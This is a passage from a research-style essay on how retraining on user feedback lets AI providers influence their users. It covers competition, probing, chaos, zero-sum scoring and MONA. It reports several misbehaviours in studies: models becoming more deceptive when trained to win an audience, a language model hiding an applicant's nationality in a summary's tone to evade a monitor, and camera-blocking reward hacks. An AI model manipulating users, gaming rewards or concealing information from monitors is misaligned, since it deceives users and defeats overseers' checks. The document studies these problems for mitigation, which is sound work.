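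| Provider 2 | −1 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Best single model | −0.9 | 98.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When τ is at least ½, habitual users make up enough of each provider's data to keep its model closer to their needs than the rival's model is. Users who choose by quality then pick the same provider as the habitual users in their group, so neither provider receives data from the other group. Provider 1's model ends up 100 times worse than the best single model, and this ratio grows as provider 1's group gets smaller.

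Yet every user in this market gets a perfect answer. Provider 1's loss of 99 comes almost entirely from people who never use it. The trap harms users if they have to switch, perhaps because their provider closes, or if habit keeps them with a provider that fits them badly. It also matters to a provider that wants to grow. The market settled at a self-consistent point without any selection between versions or any change in what users want.

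Experiments with simulated users suggest that the trap isn't limited to this example. Narang, Dean and colleagues trained competing models to predict employment in census data, film ratings, and whether Amazon reviews were positive. With τ = 0.3, below the range their theorem covers, providers still did much worse on the whole population than a model trained on everyone's data. But the researchers chose each user's habitual provider themselves, and in the census and film experiments they grouped similar people and gave everyone in a group the same one, which favours specialisation from the start.

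### Training on rivals' answers

Their remedy is *probing*. Before training on its own users, a provider sends a sample of requests to its rivals and records the answers. During training, it mixes these examples with its users' data, giving them a weight p. Which rivals it should ask depends on what it knows:

- If most rivals have good general models, it can ask them all and take the median answer.
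- If it knows that one rival is good overall, it can copy that one.
- If it knows which provider each kind of user prefers, it can send each request to that provider. This works even if no rival is good overall.

Given enough probing examples, the provider's whole-population loss is at most a constant times

((p + 1)/p) × ε + B,

where ε is the loss of the best single model and B is the average squared error of the copied answers. Probing therefore puts a ceiling on the loss, but a weak one if the rivals' answers are bad.

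In the census experiment, one provider's accuracy rose from about 60 per cent without probing to about 78 per cent with p = 0.8, roughly one percentage point below a model trained on everyone's data. About 50 probing examples were enough for most of the gain. In the film experiment, the probing provider's squared error fell from about 6.2 to 3.5.

Probing can make a provider worse for the users it already has. If provider 1 in the two-group example gives the copied answers a weight of p = 1, its model moves from θ = 9 to θ = −0.8. Its loss on the whole population falls from 99 to 1, but its loss on its own users rises from 0 to 96, because one number can't fit both groups. A large language model could tell many kinds of user apart, so it would face a milder trade-off. Narang, Dean and colleagues note that a provider can choose a smaller p if it cares more about its existing users.

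Some language models have already been trained on the outputs of another company's model. Alpaca learned from text generated by GPT-3.5, and Vicuna from text generated by GPT-4. Such copying can pass on habits as well as knowledge, just as a company's old answers can pass habits to its next version. The guarantees for probing assume that a provider copies a fixed snapshot of its rivals. Narang, Dean and colleagues warn that if providers kept copying each other while they all retrained, the process might become unstable in ways that resemble model collapse, the deterioration of models that train repeatedly on generated text.

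### Users shaped by every provider at once

In the settings discussed so far, users change only which provider they use. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner et al., 2022) extends the theory of stable and optimal points to providers that all affect the same population. Provider i's data come from a distribution Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ) that depends on every provider's model. For instance, several navigation apps together determine the traffic that each tries to predict.

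The theory then has two kinds of resting point:

- At a *performatively stable equilibrium*, each provider's model is already the best fit to the data that all the current models produce.
- At a *Nash equilibrium*, no provider could lower its loss by releasing a different model while its rivals kept theirs, even counting how the data would respond.

With a single provider, these are the stable and the optimal point. The gradient of a provider's loss again has a learning term and a steering term, and the steering term covers only the provider's own effect on the data. At a Nash equilibrium the two terms cancel. Retraining follows the learning term alone, so if it settles, it settles at a stable equilibrium. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues prove that it converges to a unique one if

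√[(ε₁β₁/γ)² + … + (εₙβₙ/γ)²] < 1,

where εᵢ is how strongly provider i's data respond to changes in the models, βᵢ is the smoothness of its loss and γ is the curvature. With one provider, this is the familiar condition that εβ/γ is below 1.

To reach a Nash equilibrium, providers have to estimate their own influence on the data. In one method, each provider repeatedly releases a slightly randomised variant of its model alongside the current one and learns from the difference in the data. Even then, convergence requires stronger assumptions than it does for retraining.

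They compared the two equilibria in a simulation of two ride-hailing firms based on Uber and Lyft trips in Boston. The Nash equilibrium achieved about 90 per cent of the best joint result for the firms, and the stable equilibrium about 83 per cent. These figures leave out the passengers, who may not benefit from steering that helps the firms. When both firms took account of how demand responds to prices, they raised prices in most locations and earned more, while demand fell.

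### How many providers can make retraining unstable

Adding providers can destabilise a loop that settles with just one. In the biased-coin example, a single forecaster with ε = 0.25 settles at θ = 0.267. If four identical forecasters each have this much influence on the coin, the true chance of heads for coins marked +1 is ½ + 0.2 + 4 × 0.25 × θ. Each retraining then adds 0.2 to θ until the forecasts reach certainty.

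Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, show that forecasts can become chaotic when outcomes move against them, as traffic does. In their model, forecasters predict the same outcome by dividing a total weight of 1 among several features, and they update the weights in small steps. Their collective effect on the outcome, L, is the sum of their individual influences. For any given L, the forecasts converge if the steps are small enough, but for any given step size, they become chaotic once L is large enough. Chaos here means that some forecasts never settle, and that forecasts from different starting points can repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate.

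Their simulation has two features, and the stable weight on the first is 0.7. If each forecaster adds 1 to L and all start from the same weights, their formula with a step size of 0.05 implies that this weight settles near 0.7 with eight forecasters but swings around 0.7 indefinitely with nine. With fourteen, the forecasts are chaotic, and a weight that starts at 0.2 goes to 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96.

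The chaos doesn't depend on an incentive to steer users. In Piliouras and Yu's setting, the stable and optimal points coincide, so forecasters would gain nothing by following the steering term. Erratic changes across an industry's models therefore don't show that anyone is trying to influence users. The proof of chaos also requires self-defeating feedback, which is more typical of commuters than of chatbot users who come to like what they are given.

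Pooling old data with new can also help when there are several providers. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* extends its result for one provider to this case. Suitable learning methods still produce a mixture of releases that is stable on average, although individual releases may keep changing.

### Whether competition weakens the incentive to influence

Suppose an assistant can make its users easier to please by giving slightly worse answers for a while. The worse answers lose its provider 1 point of approval, and the change in users eventually adds 3 points in total across all providers. A sole provider has a net gain of 2 points. If four providers share the users equally, each receives 0.75, so the provider that caused the change has a net loss of 0.25. With equal shares, a provider gains from influencing users only if there are fewer than three providers.

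Yet if all four influenced their users, each would give up 1 and receive 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, except that the other players are rival providers rather than the learner's own later self. Here too, cooperation is the unwanted outcome, so users may be glad when the providers fail to cooperate.

The coin shows the same effect in the theory's own terms. Let n forecasters share the influence of ε = 0.25 equally, so that the coin responds to their average forecast. The stable equilibrium stays at θ = 0.267 for any n. The Nash equilibrium is

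θ = 0.2 / (0.75 − 0.25/n).

| Forecasters | θ | Forecast for X = +1 | True chance | Loss of each forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 82% | 78% | 0.173 |
| 4 | 0.291 | 79.1% | 77.3% | 0.176 |
| 10 | 0.276 | 77.6% | 76.9% | 0.178 |
| Stable equilibrium | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |

Each forecaster takes the full penalty for its own exaggeration but moves the coin by only 1/n as much, so exaggeration fades as competitors join. Hardt and colleagues prove this more generally for firms that have the same loss and equal shares of the population. As the number of firms grows, a Nash equilibrium in which they all use the same model approaches a stable point of the single-firm market. If the firms collude, they can choose the optimal point instead, as a monopolist would. Firms owned by the same investors can do this without a secret agreement if the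 investors want them to.

Competition removes the incentive to steer in this example, but not the influence itself, because even the stable forecasts move the coin.

The argument also applies when a company chooses between its own versions, though for a slightly different reason. Rivals' gains don't count against a version in the company's own A/B test, and rivals affect the users in both test groups alike. But if people have only a quarter of their conversations with the company, a version has a quarter of the opportunities to change them. If influence grows in proportion to exposure, the version again loses 1 point per conversation and gains back 0.75.

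This dilution depends on people dividing their time between providers. If each group settles on a single provider, as Dean and colleagues predict, that provider gets all of the group's conversations, and four providers can behave like four small monopolies. Competition then discourages a provider from influencing its users only to the extent that the users it has changed later leave and it loses the benefit.

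### Influence that ties users to one provider

The calculation reverses if the change makes people attached to one assistant instead of making them easier to please in general, perhaps because they get used to its style or come to feel that it knows them. Competition can then create an incentive that a monopolist would not have. A sole provider gains little from attachment because its users have nowhere else to go, while a provider with rivals keeps customers who would otherwise have left. If that provider loses 1 point by creating the attachment and gains 3 by keeping those customers, it comes out 2 points ahead and shares none of that gain with its rivals.

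Hardt and colleagues prove that two competing firms can be enough to reduce each firm's performative power to zero, but this result, their strongest about competition, doesn't cover providers retraining on the same users. In their model, each firm sets a threshold for accepting people, such as a minimum credit score, and people can change their own score with some effort. People go to whichever firm offers them more, and firms can't set thresholds that lose money. A firm that raised its threshold would lose everyone to its rival, so it couldn't make anyone work harder for acceptance, and a firm that lowered it would lose money. Similarly, in economics, price competition between two sellers of identical goods can be enough to eliminate all profit.

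The proof relies on people seeing the two services as perfect substitutes and switching freely, but attachment makes both less likely. Attachment also makes the alternatives feel worse, which could raise the upper bound on a firm's power, since that bound depends on the service's advantage over the best alternative.

Research on real users has found signs of both kinds of influence. In the month-long trials, users became more open to AI companionship and support, which could benefit any provider, whereas the protests over the retirement of GPT-4o suggest attachment to a particular model. Whether competition weakens or strengthens the incentive depends on how much of an assistant's influence would carry over to a rival, which nobody has measured.

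### Training models to win an audience

The best-known experiment on competition between language models supports a more pessimistic view than Hardt and colleagues' theorems. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A model wrote competing versions of each message, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

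The table shows the results with text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50 per cent, in percentage points. The last two columns give the share of messages that another language model, GPT-4o, flagged as misrepresenting the product (for sales) or as disinformation (for the other two tasks).

| Task | Model | Gain | Flagged before | Flagged after |
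|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception usually increased, even though the models were told to stay truthful. But deception did not rise steadily with success. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57 per cent although its win rate hardly changed. The paper's headline figures of 6.3 per cent more sales and 14 per cent more deception come from two different training methods. The gains may carry over to real people, at least in sales, since human judges preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

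El and Zou describe the outcome as a race to the bottom driven by market competition, but their experiment doesn't separate competition from ordinary training on preferences. The training compared several messages from the same model, and a monopolist that asked its customers to choose between two drafts would train its model in much the same way. Testing the effect of competition would require comparing the results with those of a sole provider whose customers could only accept or refuse.

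The experiment also doesn't test influence on future feedback, because the simulated audience was the same in every comparison. A misleading pitch wins the sale immediately, and the whole benefit goes to the model that wrote it, even when rivals share the market. El and Zou's results are therefore compatible with those of Hardt and colleagues. Competition can discourage a company from slowly making people easier to please while still rewarding it for misleading them today.

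### Shared rating sites

Companies also compete for the votes of the same people on public rating sites. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million such comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

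"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a few large companies could test many variants privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Even if 27 variants were equally good, chance alone would put the highest measured score about two standard deviations of measurement error above their true level. If the variants really differ, picking the best of 27 is an outer loop that selects much more strongly than a choice between two candidates.

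Providers can also use the site's data in the inner loop. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. In an experiment, when they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on test prompts resembling the site's rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

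This selects strongly for answers that win a single comparison, which flattery or an attractive layout may help with. It gives a variant little credit for changing the voters, because a visitor who becomes easier to please will next judge two anonymous models, probably from other companies, so any benefit spreads across the whole site. Of the four conditions for selecting influence, variation is plentiful but attribution is close to zero.

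Across the market as a whole, people know which assistant they are using, and a company that keeps its users gains revenue and feedback for years. A company's models normally inherit little from its rivals' models, but they can inherit more if they are trained on a successful rival's answers. If an assistant keeps its users by making them attached to it, and other companies imitate its answers because it leads the market, the tendency could spread between companies even if none of them had compared two versions for their long-run effects. No experiment has yet tested this, and habits visible in single answers would be easier to copy than influence that builds up over months.

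## Ways to remove or weaken the incentive

A provider that shares its users with rivals gains less from influencing them, because part of the benefit goes to the rivals. A company can deliberately create the same effect by having several versions of its own model share users. Selection for influence requires variation, inheritance, timing and attribution, and stops if any of the four is missing. Variation is the hardest to remove, because almost any change to a model may also change how it affects people. The known measures therefore target one of the other three conditions or change what the model is scored on.

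### Passing the benefit to a rival

Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues proposed, attacks attribution. It works like this:

1. The developer trains N learners in N copies of the same environment, one learner to a copy.
2. Each learner takes one action, receives its reward and moves on to the next copy. The learner in the last copy moves to the first.
3. Whatever a learner has changed stays behind, and the next learner to arrive has to deal with it.
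4. The outer loop compares the learners after T steps. If N is larger than T, no learner has been in the same copy twice by then.

In the prisoner's dilemma test, a learner that defects with probability p normally earns −p/2 per round in the long run, so cooperators score higher. With swapping, it earns p/2 − q, where q is the defection probability of the learner that previously occupied its copy of the environment. A learner's own defections now only raise its score, so selection favours defection, which is the intended behaviour in this test.

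With swapping, the results of both toy tests were close to those without an outer loop. Swapping also worked on the Q-learner, which had no outer loop, reducing the number of runs in which it cooperated most of the time from 10 of 30 to zero.

The main exception was a population of 10 learners compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Chance may explain this. Each learner's score is then a single reward, which changes by 1 with the previous occupant's move but by only ½ with the learner's own. A cooperator that follows a cooperator therefore outranks a defector that follows a defector. Defectors still do better on average, but in a population of 10, a few lucky cooperators can spread widely.

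In the news simulation, swapping had no clear effect on how fast or how far users changed under population-based training, and it made ordinary learners learn less well. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit it because the users in each copy of the simulation develop different tastes, so a recommender that has just adapted to one group is moved to another that needs different recommendations.

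The method is harder to apply to real users because a company can't duplicate them the way a developer can duplicate a simulation. It could divide its users into groups and rotate versions among them, but the groups would drift apart, as the simulated copies did. Reassigning users individually at random avoids this because every version then always serves a cross-section of all users. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect each other, but real users influence one another when they show friends good answers, pick up habits from colleagues and publish generated text.

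Reassignment also has to happen before a version can benefit much from its influence on a user. If a version can make a user easier to please within a day but serves that user for a week, it gets better feedback for most of the week. Daily reassignment would fix this, but the assistant's manner would change every day. No schedule helps against influence within a single conversation, or when users become attached to one version's style, because they reward only that version when it returns.

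Random reassignment also removes the credit for good influence. If one version gradually teaches people to ask clearer questions, the other versions receive those clearer questions too, so it scores no better in the test than a version that teaches people nothing.

### Starting again from a base model

Restarting every version from the same base model keeps it from inheriting the previous version's weights. In the fine-tuning experiments, repeated preference training strengthened several traits when each version started from the last one's weights, but almost never when each started from the base model. A company that restarts can still pick the more influential of two candidates, but the next version won't build on that candidate's weights.

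Restarting requires the company to repeat training it has already done. The protection is also incomplete, because old conversations and reused reward settings can carry a habit into the new version, as they may have done with ChatGPT's goblins. To prevent this, a company would have to stop training on text from earlier versions and keep a training setting only if it had a reason other than past ratings, but it would then lose much of the benefit of collecting feedback.

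### Judging before users have changed

A short test weakens the incentive by ending before most of a version's influence on its users has built up. If that influence builds up as slowly as the effects of ranking changes on social media, a one-day test captures only about 2 per cent of it. This works only if the judges are new to the version, because long-term users' ratings would reflect its earlier influence on them, even in a one-day test.

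The choice of raters therefore matters at least as much as the length of the test. A chat company could choose between versions using only the ratings of a fresh group, like the one Hohnhold and colleagues used to measure learning. Members of this group would see the new version for one day and the standard version the rest of the time. In the earlier illustration, version B would then lose to version A, no matter how much version B had changed its regular users.

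However, the standard system has shaped these judges' habits, so they may prefer a candidate that resembles it. People with less exposure to the system would be less biased in this way. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that large platforms keep a *holdout group*, which sees none of the changes under test, to measure the combined long-term effect of many experiments. Members of a holdout group for a chat assistant would have to stay on an old version, perhaps for years, and might be poor judges of features that only regular users need.

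The larger drawback is the loss of useful information, since short tests can favour the worse product, as they did at Bing and YouTube. A company that ignores what happens after the first day protects its users from selection for slow manipulation, but it may give them a product they will be tired of in a month.

### Scoring predictors against each other

Another approach leaves the system's influence in place but changes how the system is scored, so that it gains nothing from using that influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) develops this approach for AI systems that advise on decisions.

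Hudson's example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. A prediction of 90 per cent triggers the care, which makes the prediction badly wrong. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70 per cent, the closest to 90 that doesn't trigger the care, and it leaves these patients with a 90 per cent risk of death.

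The hospital could instead ask for two predictions, one for each course of action, and choose the better course. But a single predictor can still gain by lying. If it is honest, the hospital gives the care, and the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely says that 95 per cent will die even with care, the hospital withholds the care, so the lie is never tested. The predictor is graded only on its honest prediction of 90 per cent for untreated patients, with an expected error of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An earlier theorem shows that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with one predictor if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

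Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others, so that the payments always add up to zero. For each action, the hospital believes the most favourable prediction that anyone has made. With two predictors who agree about untreated patients, the outcomes are:

| Predicted deaths with extra care | Hospital's decision | Expected errors | Payments |
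|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 20% | gives care | 0.16 and 0.16 | 0 and 0 |
| One says 95%, the other 20% | gives care | 0.72 and 0.16 | −0.56 and +0.56 |
| Both say 95% | withholds care | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0 and 0 |

A predictor no longer gains by making patients easier to predict, because that lowers both predictors' errors equally. If both predictors misreport, either can gain 0.56 by reporting accurately instead. A predictor also doesn't gain by overstating how good a bad option is, because the hospital would choose that option and the result would expose the error.

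Hudson proves that when all predictors know the true probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action it prefers. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this, so honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

In a toy experiment, neural networks predicted which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions, and a simulated user chose an action based on the predictions. The training deliberately gave the networks credit for affecting that choice. Networks trained without the zero-sum score became more accurate about the actions the user took but much less accurate about actions in general, and the user's results stopped improving early. With the score, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user did better. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation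 from networks that had already learned it. One version of this training, which compared two slightly different predictions from the same network, worked faster and more completely than cutting off the credit for influence.

A chat company could imitate this by scoring each version on how far it beats another version with the same user at the same moment. If earlier flattery has made the user rate more generously, both versions' ratings rise and the difference between them stays the same. The theorem doesn't apply here, however, because it relies on an outcome that shows which predictor was right, such as whether a patient survived. A chat company would be relying on ratings from a user whom the versions may have influenced. A version can also win the comparison by flattering the user during it.

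### An overseer's forecast in place of later outcomes

Myopic training gives a model no credit for planning ahead, even when the plan is good. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"; Farquhar et al.) restores some of that credit by adding an *approval* term to the immediate reward, based on an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The model still learns from one step at a time, so any foresight it acquires comes from the overseer's judgment and not from what later happened.

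In one experiment, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model made nearly perfect decisions because it learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. With MONA, its accuracy was roughly 70 per cent, the most it could achieve without using nationality.

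The result depended on where the approval came from. In a variation, a frozen model finished the task from each summary, and the quality of its decision was used as the approval. The model being trained then learned the hack again, writing summaries whose tone steered the frozen model towards the right decision, although it still received no credit for its own later decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. One of the safest is to base approval on the overseer's prediction of how they would finish the task themselves. The overseer's estimate of the action's value comes next, followed by a forecast from a more powerful predictor and then simulated outcomes. The method that depends most on outcomes is to reward what the overseer sees actually happen, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

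MONA also reduces performance, because a model can't learn a plan that is excellent but looks pointless to the overseer, such as the move that surprised experts when AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016. Farquhar and colleagues present the method as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for those of 2025.

Replacing ideal approval with learned approval may make a program less likely to do the intended task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a small grid world in which a program should push one box into a hole but can block a camera to score twice. In the original results, ordinary training led to this hack 91.5 per cent of the time, while MONA with ideal approval led to the intended behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained simple classifiers to recognise intended and hacked behaviour and used the difference between their outputs as the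 approval. The best version never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, and Heath acknowledges that a program that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. This version trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run.

### When the overseer learns from earlier versions

A company that used MONA would want to improve its overseer, most obviously by drawing on records of how answers from earlier versions of the model turned out. This could bring back the long-term incentive.

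In the prisoner's dilemma test, for example, cooperating lowers the learner's immediate reward by ½ but raises its reward in the next round by 1. If an overseer trains on records of past rounds and learns to predict that increase, it will give cooperation 1 more in approval than defection, so even a learner with γ = 0 gains ½ by cooperating. This restores the incentive in one update, without an outer loop that compares learners.

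The same thing can happen in general. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the long-run value of continuing as some expert would, MONA produces a strategy at least as good as the expert's. If developers replace the expert with the previous version and refit the approval to its results after every release, they are doing *policy iteration*, a standard reinforcement learning method that finds the best long-run strategy in simple problems. The repeated releases would then optimize for long-run value even though each version was trained short-sightedly.

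Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that MONA prevents retraining on user feedback from selecting for influence on future feedback. Their incentive theorem concerns actions within one episode, and the overseers in their language-model experiments were fixed models. They also write, in a post about the paper, that approval must not include rewards propagated back from outcomes, and retraining the overseer on users' later ratings breaks that rule. In the discussion of the post, one reader suggested letting a trusted but weaker model judge a stronger model's ideas and learn which ones work. Someone warned in reply that if the judge keeps training on reward, the two models will end up doing whatever maximises reward.

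The overseer's training data determines how much of the incentive returns. If the data covers only single conversations, the overseer can't learn that flattery in March raises ratings in June. If the data follows the same people for months and higher ratings count as success, the overseer can learn this pattern and would then approve of flattery immediately, possibly without anyone noticing why.

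Updating the overseer on people's judgments of single answers is safer, but those people may have come to like flattery from using earlier versions. They would then approve of the next version's flattery. This counts as settling at a self-consistent point, because no earlier version was rewarded for changing the judges. The company could limit the effect by recruiting judges who don't use the product.

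### Hiding an incentive or stating it

Context swapping, short tests and myopic training all hide the incentive to influence users instead of removing it. The main argument for this approach, from Krueger and colleagues, is that a performance measure specifies what the designers want but not which ways of achieving it they would accept. Nobody can list every unacceptable way in advance and set a penalty for each, but hiding the incentive rules out a whole class of strategies without anyone having to describe them.

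They also point out that if a team doesn't know that an incentive exists, or which feature of the training hides it, a harmless-looking change can reveal it. An engineer who lengthens an A/B test to get more reliable results may not know that the short test was protecting users.

The opposing view is that a company should openly measure its influence on users and optimise it for their benefit. Models change people whether or not the company measures the effect, and a company that doesn't measure it can't tell whether it is making users better informed or more dependent. Google used its long-running studies to rank advertisements, which shows that the approach can succeed.

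That success depended on conditions that a chat company may lack. Even Google had very little data for predicting long-run effects, because each study took so long, and Hohnhold and colleagues warn that the usual checks against overfitting can fail with so few cases. Their models worked for changes in the number and quality of advertisements, but they found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict. A new conversational style may be more like a design change.

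Above all, the company needs a measure of benefit that its influence can't inflate. In Google's case, people clicked more because the advertisements had become better. With an assistant, ratings and return visits may rise either because it helps people or because they have become attached to it. Hudson describes the same difficulty with an alternative to zero-sum scoring in which the expert chooses the action and is rewarded in proportion to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. This removes the conflict of interest if the decision-maker can state what they value, but it can fail if the outcome changes their values or their ability to report them.

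Some measures are harder to inflate than users' own ratings. A company could test whether people who have used the assistant for months have become better at solving problems without it, or ask people who don't use the product to judge how users now behave. Choosing either measure requires a view about which changes in users are good.

A company could also combine the two approaches by ranking its candidates only on ratings from people new to them, then running a long study of the winner and withdrawing it if regular users became worse off. Slow influence would then never help a version win, and the company would still learn about slow damage. The long study would still be a form of selection, though, and versions whose harm it didn't measure would survive it.
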